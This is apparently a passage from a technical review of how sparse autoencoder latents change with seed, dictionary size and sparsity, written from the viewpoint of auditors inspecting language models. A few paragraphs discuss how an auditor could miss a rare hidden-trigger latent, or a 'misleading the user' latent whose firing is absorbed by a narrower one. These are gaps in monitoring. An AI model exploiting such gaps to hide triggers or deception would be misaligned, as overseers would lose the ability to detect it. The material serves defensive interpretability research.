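Gerasimov and colleagues also had a language model describe the latents. Unstable latents more often responded to spelling, such as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words", while stable ones more often responded to phrases or meanings, such as "no longer" and similar negations. Among descriptions that scored above 0.7, "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of those for unstable latents and 11.3 per cent of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1 and 32.0 per cent. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups from their descriptions alone with 88 per cent accuracy.

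Stable latents had better descriptions on average, and 4.5 times as many perfect scores. But about 1,000 of the roughly 1,600 unstable latents also had a description scoring above 0.7, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another training run.

To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues set $N$ randomly chosen stable latents to zero and, separately, $4N$ unstable ones. Using four times as many unstable latents more than makes up for their lower firing rate, since stable latents fire about 2.4 times as often. They measured how much explained variance the SAE lost. They also put the altered reconstruction into GPT-2 in place of the real activation and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They averaged the results over ten random draws for each $N$.

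Removing the unstable latents lowered explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on prediction. Removing a quarter as many stable latents hurt both measures much more. The test does not control for how strongly the latents activate, and very strong activations are more common among the stable ones. But that difference is part of the finding that the stable half of the dictionary contributes most to reconstruction and prediction on ordinary text.

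### Different axes in a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents occupy the same region of activation space in every run, and that each run divides this region differently. If these latents were pure noise, each run should instead scatter them in new directions.

One piece of evidence is the effective rank, which counts the dimensions a set of vectors fills, giving less weight to those it barely uses. The unstable decoder vectors fill about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59 to 65 per cent), while equal-sized samples of stable ones fill about 620. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also account for another run's unstable latents nearly as well as for the latents they came from. This result is more convincing for the leading few directions than for large numbers of them, because even a random subspace of 500 dimensions captures 65 per cent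 of a vector's squared length on average.

Gerasimov and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the size of the subspace. They trained a simple classifier to identify a run's unstable latents from their decoder vectors, then applied it to a run with another seed. It did almost as well there, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of around 0.7 in both cases. Calling every latent unstable would score about 0.2. The individual unstable vectors differ between runs, but they lie in recognisably the same part of the space.

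To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained on this data from different seeds recovered the 80 features almost perfectly every time, but the latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time and matched the true features poorly.

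The uniqueness theorem from sparse coding does not apply to such data. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so with 20 features in a plane, many different combinations give the same point. The data do not determine which combination is true.

However, rotating the axes within the plane cannot by itself produce a figure as low as 25 per cent under the usual matching rule. Two directions in a plane match at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 if they are within 46 degrees of each other, which happens by chance one time in four. If the second dictionary had only three latents at random angles in the plane, a given latent would have a 58 per cent chance of a match. With 20, the chance would be over 99 per cent. The trained latents must therefore also tilt out of the plane, presumably because they mix in parts of other features. In GPT-2, rotation alone could be enough, because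 two random directions in a subspace of several hundred dimensions almost never reach a similarity of 0.7.

The artificial data does contain the 20 features, but the SAE fails to separate them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them from the reconstruction error. On inputs where only one unstable latent was active, they added the error back to that latent's decoder vector. If the SAE has the other features right, the sum is the true feature. They then clustered these sums and used the cluster centres as new decoder vectors, which brought the latents substantially closer to the true features. The method is not yet practical because it requires knowing the number of features in the plane in advance.

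A real model may have no single set of features to recover. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined concepts that vary continuously in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the activations for these concepts lie on smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a loop, and moving an activation from Wednesday towards Thursday gradually changes the model's output.

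An SAE can reconstruct a manifold with a few latents that are active together and span the whole space containing it, or with many latents that each cover a short section. Neither method determines exactly which latents the SAE learns. One dictionary might have a latent for the years 1950 to 1960 and another a latent for 1955 to 1965, and both could reconstruct the activations equally well. In Llama, SAEs of five designs used a mixture of the two methods, with many partly redundant latents. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different seeds may give "different but equally valid decompositions". Their main experiments compare SAE designs and sparsity levels rather than seeds, so this explanation of seed dependence is plausible but not tested directly.

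If the model has definite features that SAEs fail to separate, a better training method could make independent runs recover the same ones. If the model has a manifold instead, two auditors can expect to agree only on its shape, and they would have to compare groups of latents.

Lim and colleagues found some evidence that does not fit easily with either version. In Pythia 70M, latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more reproducible, and crowding was the best single predictor that a latent would come back. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region leaves more room to rotate. They also found that stable latents were not just chance matches to some nearby direction in a shared subspace. A stable latent and its match fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was practically zero. This makes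 the matches among stable latents more credible, but leaves open what happens to the unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that every unstable latent results from an arbitrary choice of axes.

### The same test on an untrained network

A finding about a trained model should not hold for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described a sample of latents, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones on which the latent fired.

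The scores for trained and random weights overlapped for the largest model and were further apart for the smallest. Scores dropped to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced the input to the trained model with fresh random vectors for every token. They suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random layers preserve or even strengthen. Latents from random models mostly fired on one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues claim only that good descriptions do not show that SAEs have found what a model has learned, not that SAEs miss it.

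Reappearance distinguishes a trained GPT-2 from one with random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on the random-weight model, descriptions could still score highly, but the share of stable latents fell sharply and most latents were unstable. This held over a wide range of cosine thresholds. In the abstract of the conference version, they recommend stability as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check".

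Good evidence supports using stability across runs as a null check, since a dictionary with almost no stable latents resembles one trained on an untrained network. Using stability as a filter to decide which individual latents to trust is riskier. All the runs share the same text, objective and data order, so an artefact of any of these can also recur every time. A latent that recurs in every run may still play no part in the model's answers, and an auditor can only find this out by intervening on it.

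### When a missing latent matters

The masking test could miss unstable latents that matter to auditors. Its measures are averages over ordinary web text, so a latent that rarely fires hardly affects them, however large its effect when it fires. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it makes the model give the correct next token about 150 times less probability. The loss then rises by 5 on that token but by only 0.00005 on average, far too little for such a test to detect. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger is looking for this kind of rare but large effect. The trigger may well be an odd string of characters, and latents for strings are especially common among the unstable ones.

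Standard benchmarks might not reveal the gap either. The BatchTopK SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2 per cent of its latents with their reference, yet did about as well on a test of whether a known concept can be read from a single latent. This is reassuring for concepts that someone has thought of and collected examples for, but not for rare behaviours that no one suspects.

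If unstable latents share a subspace between runs, information missing from one latent is probably still present in a combination of others. An auditor who has examples of the trigger could find it by training a classifier on all the latents. But an auditor who has no examples and searches the latent descriptions for something suspicious needs a single latent that represents the trigger, and whether one exists may depend on the seed.

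## Changing the size of the dictionary

Two auditors may well choose different dictionary sizes as well as different seeds, because nobody knows the right size in advance. A larger dictionary can split a broad latent into narrower ones, capture things the smaller one missed, or merge simple latents into composites. Each of these effects undermines an auditor's report in a different way.

### Base64 strings and chemical elements

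*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "feature splitting". The researchers trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of the three fired mainly on letters and another on digits. The third had no obvious meaning until the researchers decoded the strings it fired on and found readable text.

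The narrower latents also affect the model's predictions differently. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words such as "denominator", while a narrower one for "the" in machine-learning text raises the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would produce an ideal set of "true features", which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, the exact size would matter little, because auditors would see the same features in more or less detail. But their own examples showed a messier relation between sizes, with latents merging as well as splitting.

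Even pure splitting can mislead an auditor. Suppose an auditor using the dictionary with 4,096 latents finds only the latent for base64 digits and removes it to see whether the model's output depends on base64. The other two base64 latents remain, so the output may hardly change, and the auditor may wrongly report that the output does not depend on base64. With 512 latents, an auditor looking for something as specific as readable text in base64 would find no latent for it and could wrongly report that the model does not represent it.

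Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. A larger dictionary had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked, which Leask and colleagues cite as an early sign that larger dictionaries also add new content. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all.

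These dictionaries also had fewer working latents than their nominal sizes suggest. On a sample of 10 million tokens, 2 per cent of latents never fired in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. The largest therefore had about 12 million working latents out of 34 million. This count would miss any latent for something too rare to appear in the sample.

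A LessWrong post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, pairs safety-relevant latents from the smallest dictionary with similar ones from the largest. "Villainous plots to take over the world" is paired with "Expressions of desire to seize power", and "Descriptions of making weapons or drugs" with a latent that covers only making drugs. Two auditors using different dictionaries might both report that the model represents power-seeking, but one would have found a latent whose label sounds like fiction and the other a latent whose label is closer to a stated wish. The pairs are based on the wording of the labels, so they don't show that the latents behave alike.

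### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues developed a way to test which latents in a larger dictionary are new. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active latents, plus a constant. One can therefore take a latent $j$ from the larger SAE, add its contribution to the smaller SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$, and measure the error again:

$$\hat{h}' = \hat{h} + z_j d_j$$

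Here $z_j$ is how strongly the latent fires and $d_j$ is its decoder vector. If the error falls, the latent represents something the smaller SAE missed, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, and the new latent adds it a second time. For example, suppose the activation has a component of 1 along $d_j$ and the new latent contributes 1. If the smaller SAE had captured only 0.2 of that component, the squared error along $d_j$ falls from 0.64 to 0.04. If it had captured 0.9, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.81.

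They applied this procedure, called stitching, to eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. They also used two Gemma Scope SAEs, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The GPT-2 SAEs were all trained on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty. Their L0 was between 42 and 44 except in the two smallest, where it was 35 and 40, so differences in sparsity do not explain much of the effect of size.

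Testing latents in every combination would take far too much computing, so Leask and colleagues sorted them by their highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary, using the 0.7 threshold. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43 per cent) had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Both SAEs have higher reconstruction error where this latent fires than elsewhere, but the increase is about twice as large for the smaller SAE (0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger). The pattern is similar on average across all 657.

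Changing the seed explains little of this. When Leask and colleagues compared ReLU SAEs of equal size, 94 per cent of latents had a match. With TopK SAEs, it would have been much harder to separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

Adding all the unmatched latents to the 768-latent SAE lowered its error by almost 10 per cent. The 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18 per cent lower, so new content accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest comes from a second step, exchanging overlapping latents. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the similarity threshold, then replaced the smaller SAE's latents in each connected group with the larger SAE's. Some groups were ordinary splits, with one latent from the smaller SAE and two from the larger. In others, a single latent from the larger SAE resembled several from the smaller one, which splitting does not explain.

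The novel latents cast doubt on claims that a feature is absent, but not on claims that one is present. An auditor with the smallest dictionary could describe its latents correctly and still have no way of knowing about "make sure". Reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents, though by less with each doubling, so the experiment doesn't identify a size at which a missing latent would be good evidence of a missing feature.

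### Composite latents

The large SAE's latents that resemble several latents from a smaller SAE may be composites. Leask and colleagues explain why a large SAE might learn composites with the example of an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

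The loss is lower for the second dictionary. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles and have length 1, and the activation for a blue square is their sum. The six-latent dictionary reconstructs it perfectly with two activations of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. A single decoder vector of length 1 pointing along the sum also reconstructs it perfectly, with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41. The extra latents in the dictionary add nothing to the penalty when they are inactive. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but using one composite latent in place of two frees one of the $k$ active places for another latent.

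In the nine-latent dictionary, no latent stands for "blue", although three depend on it. An auditor who searches the dictionary for that colour could wrongly report that the network does not represent it. An auditor could also report a feature that the network lacks. For example, a latent for lying about money would look like an alarming specialised feature, but it might only combine a general feature for lying with one for money.

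To find out whether real latents are composites, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of on activations. They call this a meta-SAE. It learned 2,304 meta-latents from the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE, with about four active for each vector. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words starting with a capital E.

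The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors. To test whether its decompositions made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the four wrong options described random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough to choose correctly. The unexplained 45 per cent of the variance may also contain the information that distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

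The meta-latents were similar to the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's decoder vector with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar size, then retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. Latents in a large dictionary can therefore be approximated fairly well as combinations of latents from a small one.

A meta-SAE's decomposition of an Einstein feature does not establish that the model itself represents Einstein as a combination of other features. Bricken and colleagues argue that features with similar effects on the output should have similar directions. If the model had a separate Einstein feature that affected its predictions much as its features for scientists do, a meta-SAE could still decompose it in the same way.

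Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. On eight datasets, they measured how well a single latent could identify a known property, such as the sentiment of an Amazon review or the language of a text. The effect of dictionary size differed across datasets. An auditor with labelled examples can choose a size this way, but auditors interested in different properties might choose different sizes.

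### Latents that survive a change of size

Peng and colleagues argue that these differences are compatible with a single true set of features. In their theory, a dictionary too small to hold them all learns the most common ones, and a larger dictionary keeps those and adds rarer ones. They compare this to having a small vocabulary and seeing a tree by a sidewalk every day. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more useful than one word for "sidewalk-tree". The combined word would be handy for the daily sight, but describing a tree anywhere else would then take two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no-sidewalk".

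To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the latents in dictionaries of around 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes, and the rest were missing from at least one. This is consistent with the 43 per cent of unmatched latents on GPT-2, because Leask and colleagues counted the latents that the larger dictionary added, while Peng and colleagues counted the latents from the smaller dictionary that the larger ones kept.

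The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting will return once a dictionary has room for both it and the narrower ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. At every level, the SAEs recovered the categories best with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. In some cases, recovery of a broad category fell and then rose again as the dictionary grew, so an auditor could find a broad latent in a small dictionary, lose it in a medium-sized one and find it again in a large one.

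The theory does not rule out composite latents such as the one for "blue square". Its prediction about growing dictionaries applies only while there are fewer latents than true features, and the example has nine latents for six features. Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem covers dictionaries with spare latents, but it assumes, roughly, that features vary independently in strength, whereas one direction can represent both "blue" and "square" only if their strengths always have the same ratio. Since nobody knows how many features a real model has, an auditor cannot tell when a dictionary is large enough for composites to be a danger.

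In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), Varadi, Marosi and Antal compared SAEs with 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 latents on a small transformer that writes molecules as strings of characters. In the early layers, the average best cosine between the smallest and largest dictionaries was above 0.92, compared with about 0.17 for random directions. Agreement was lower in deeper layers, which the researchers liken to broad concepts splitting into subtypes. When they wrote the same molecule starting from a different atom, the set of active latents changed more in the larger dictionaries. The early layers mostly represent atoms, bonds and their immediate neighbours, so their high agreement may not carry over to the more abstract features that interest auditors.

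The sparsity penalty can affect whether the number of features keeps growing with the dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a test on networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned three simple logical tasks, which set a known limit on the number of meaningful features. The dictionaries ranged from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a penalty of at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. Real models have no known limit to check against, and a steady count would not prove that the latents themselves stay the same.

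Splitting can also depend on the seed. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on artificial data built from 256 known features. No SAE recovered every feature, and only 0.42 per cent of the possible matches reached the strict cosine threshold of 0.95, even though reconstruction errors were tiny. Dictionary size affected recovery more than any other setting tested. With 512 latents, splitting was detected in 5 of 20 runs, so two auditors who use the same dictionary size may still disagree about which features have split.

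### Several sizes in one dictionary

One response to size dependence is to train a single dictionary that contains both broad and narrow latents. A Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides its latents into levels, like nesting dolls. The first level must reconstruct the activation alone, the first two must do so together, and so on. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, use the same principle in their own design and write the reconstruction loss for $L$ levels as

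$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left\|\sum_{t=1}^{l}\hat{h}_t - h\right\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{h}_t$ is the contribution of level $t$. In the example with colours and shapes, a first level of six latents is too small to hold all nine combinations, so it does better to learn the colours and shapes themselves. Later levels can add detail without replacing them. The Tree SAE also assigns each narrower latent a parent in an earlier level and lets it fire only when the parent does.

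On GPT-2, with about 24,000 latents, Cao and colleagues found less splitting and feature absorption in Tree and Matryoshka SAEs than in TopK SAEs, and much less composition. With about 6,000 latents, the Tree SAE did better than the Matryoshka SAE on these measures, and with about 49,000 the two were roughly equal. The tests score each dictionary separately, so they do not show that dictionaries of different sizes would contain the same latents. The analyst must also still choose the number of levels and their sizes. The Tree SAE has unusually many latents that never fire.

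A reliable hierarchy could make two reports easier to compare, since an auditor who finds "digits in base64" could look up the broader latent above it. But real parents are hard to identify. Earlier studies treated one latent as the parent of another if it fired nearly every time the other did. Cao and colleagues found that, under this rule, a latent for time expressions such as "today" counted as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it fired weakly on the same tokens. Another latent, which fired on a fifth of all tokens and had no clear meaning, counted as the parent of most interpretable latents. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's decoder vector to point towards the child's concept, whose direction they estimate by training a classifier to detect when the child fires. Even so, some of the pairs in their trees fail this test.

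Another response is to compare dictionaries differently. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) argues for comparing groups of latents and whole dictionaries as well as single latents. One-to-one matching can pair the single base64 latent in Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary with at most one of the three in the next dictionary, and perhaps none of them is close enough. The three together cover what the single latent covered, so two auditors who compared them as a group could recognise that they had found the same thing. Grouping would not help with "make sure", because the smaller dictionary has no latents that cover it.

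## Changing how sparse the dictionary is

After fixing the size of the dictionary, researchers still have to choose how many latents may fire on each token. They usually treat this as a trade-off, since a sparser code is easier to read but reconstructs less accurately. Experiments since 2024 show that the choice also affects which inputs a latent fires on and the direction of its decoder vector.

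### How absorption lowers the loss

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed why a specific latent can stop a more general one from firing, which is called feature absorption. Training for sparsity rewards absorption whenever one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always has the feature "starts with S".

Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for the word "short", at right angles and of length 1. The activation for "short" is then $f_1+f_2$, and for other words beginning with S it is $f_1$ (the derivation ignores all other features). The obvious dictionary has one latent for each direction, and both fire on "short". Now let a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 move part of $f_1$ into the second latent:

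$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2,\quad e_2 = f_2,\qquad d_1 = f_1,\quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder vector. On other S words, the first latent fires at 1 and the second at 0, which gives back $f_1$. On "short", the first latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

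The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the activations on "short" add up to $2-\delta$. If "short" has probability $p_{11}$ and the other S words have probability $p_{10}$, the expected L1 penalty is $p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$. The penalty is lowest at $\delta=1$, where the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short" at all.

In the proof, $d_2$ can grow to a length of $\sqrt{2}$ without adding to the penalty, but many SAEs keep decoder vectors at length 1. With that constraint, the second latent must fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, though the penalty on "short" still falls from 2 to about 1.41. The composite "blue square" latent reduces the penalty by the same amount. In a TopK SAE, absorption likewise frees one of the $k$ places.

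Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they were independent, but learned the absorbed solution when one could occur only with another. Absorption also appeared when the narrower feature came with the broader one only 95 per cent of the time. The broad latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 on inputs that had both.

### The latent that misses "short"

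To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect it from the activations. They then chose the latent in each Gemma Scope SAE whose encoder vector was closest to the probe to represent that letter. In every SAE, these latents did worse than the probes, so the activations contain first-letter information that the single latents miss.

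In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 represents "starts with S" with an F1 score of 0.81, but it does not fire on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". Its cosine similarity with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

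Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. After they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of the latent had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depends on the spelling information in latent 1085, although anyone who looked at the latent's examples would label it "the word short".

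They also defined an absorption rate, which is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if the probe recognises its letter but none of the letter's main latents activate. The latent with the largest effect on the answer must also have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect must exceed the next largest by at least 1.0.

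In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. It varied widely between letters and showed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ReLU and TopK SAEs that they trained on other models. The measured rate is probably too low, because it excludes latents that fire weakly instead of not at all, and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also can't measure absorption after layer 17, by which point Gemma has moved the letter information to another token.

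A larger dictionary therefore has a drawback for auditors. It may contain a latent for "make sure" that a smaller one lacks, but its general latents are likely to have more gaps.

### Same label, different firing

Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with low L0, but low precision and high recall in SAEs with high L0.

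Suppose two auditors each have a latent labelled "starts with S", one from a sparse dictionary and one from a dense one. The dense dictionary's latent may fire correctly on "short" and mistakenly on "phone", while the sparse dictionary's latent does not fire on either. The auditors would then disagree on whether the feature was present, even though both describe their own latent correctly.

A disagreement about the letter S is harmless, but the same could happen with a latent labelled "misleading the user". If the sparser dictionary also has a latent for misleading users about prices, its general latent might not activate in those conversations. An auditor who monitored only the general latent would then miss them. Chanin and colleagues measured only spelling, so how often this happens with deception is unknown, but their derivation applies to any feature that implies a broader one.

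Matching the two dictionaries might not reveal the problem. In the derivation, the first latent's decoder vector is $f_1$ for every value of $\delta$, so the two decoder vectors have a cosine of exactly 1. The encoder vector is $f_1$ without absorption and $f_1-f_2$ with full absorption, and the cosine between these is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707. Even Paulo and Belrose's rule, which requires both the encoder and decoder cosines to reach 0.7, would count the two latents as the same feature. With two absorbed words, the encoder cosine drops to 0.58 and the match fails. A more direct check is to compare the tokens on which the two latents fire.

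The best L0 depends on what auditors measure. Averaged over letters, the F1 score, which balances precision and recall, was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. But for rare letters such as Z, the lowest L0 was best. When Chanin and colleagues used the latents to make the model answer with a different letter, an L0 between 75 and 150 worked best.

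### When too few latents may fire

Absorption leaves the general latent's decoder vector intact, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, report a problem that changes the decoder vectors. They argue that the correct L0 is the average number of features active in the model, and that an SAE with a lower L0 mixes correlated features together.

They first tested this on artificial data with five features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started another SAE at the correct solution, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each took on a positive component of the first feature. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative component instead. In a language model, this could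 mean that a latent for French poetry contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

This happens because mixing improves reconstruction when too few latents are allowed to fire. With 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in this case would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

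In an example from the paper's proof, only one latent may fire at a time. Feature 1 occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent contain neither. A latent that points exactly along feature 1 misses feature 2 whenever both occur, so the expected error is 0.4. A latent that mixes the two features in the ratio 60 to 40 lowers the error to 0.154. Using one latent for feature 1 and another for the sum of both features would eliminate the error. This is the fully absorbed solution again, because feature 2 never occurs without feature 1.

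Too high an L0 also causes mixing. In the data with 50 features, where the correct L0 was 11, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. SAEs whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 during training learned the right features, but those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many wrong ones. Two auditors could therefore report the same final L0 but have different dictionaries if their training schedules differed.

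### Can the data reveal the right L0?

Nobody knows how many features are active in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their decoder vectors should be more alike. They therefore average the absolute cosine over all pairs of decoder vectors in a dictionary with $F$ latents:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{F(F-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

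On the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at a range of L0 values. In both models, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using a few latents at a time, tested on more than 100 tasks, also performed best around that L0. At layer 12 of Gemma, they estimated the right L0 to be about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

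This is good evidence that a very low L0 is harmful, but it doesn't identify a single best value. At layer 5 of Gemma, the curve is nearly flat over a long range above 200. At layer 12, the minimum was near 200 for BatchTopK SAEs and at 250 to 300 for JumpReLU SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. They recommend using the measure mainly to rule out clearly wrong values, and combining it with other tests where labelled data exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

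The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With only 25 latents for the 50 artificial features, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because the SAE had room only for the more common features. All of these experiments assume that the model has a definite set of features in nearly unrelated directions. If some concepts are manifolds instead, as Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama, there may be no single correct number of active features.

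The first-letter results also support a much lower L0 than 200. Those experiments used different SAEs and judged a single latent, while the classification tests at layer 12 of Gemma combined 16. On this evidence, an auditor who wants to read individual latents could reasonably choose a different L0 from one who wants to train classifiers on groups of them. A higher L0 may also make the dictionary less reproducible, since overlap between seeds fell when more latents could fire.

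### Too few latents for the features

A dictionary with too few latents can mix features even if its L0 is suitable. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging, because a latent that can't separate two features represents a compromise between them.

In the simplest case, an SAE has one latent for two features, a broad one and a narrow one that occurs only with it. Suppose the broad feature occurs alone on 30 per cent of inputs and with the narrow one on 10 per cent. A latent that points exactly along the broad feature gives an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards the narrow feature reduces the error to 0.07. A stronger L1 penalty does not prevent this, because the tilted latent fires on the same inputs as the untilted one.

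A strong L1 penalty can help if the features are only positively correlated. In one test, a coefficient of 0.1 removed the mixing, while 0.001 did not. Raising the penalty had no effect when features were negatively correlated. Auditors do not know how a model's features are correlated, so they cannot tell in advance whether more sparsity will help.

Absorption and hedging respond to dictionary size in opposite ways:

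| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for good reconstruction |
| Relation between features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect on the general latent | Silent on some true cases | Direction contains part of another feature |
| Gets worse with | More latents | Fewer latents |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, its decoder vector should move away from that feature. They measured this movement and subtracted the amount expected for random directions. In an SAE with 8,192 latents on Gemma 2 2B, adding a latent for style sheets changed an existing latent for the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to such files. Hedging was much greater in dictionaries with 4,096 latents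 or fewer, and still above zero at 65,536. L0 had only a minor effect by comparison.

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but have more hedging, because their first levels are very small. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the smaller levels less weight in the loss. Matryoshka SAEs with each level weighted at about 0.75 times the next larger one did better on several benchmarks than ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But no single weight removed both absorption and hedging in a test on artificial data whose narrow features had different frequencies. The weight is also another setting that two auditors could choose differently.

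### When the type of penalty changes the answer

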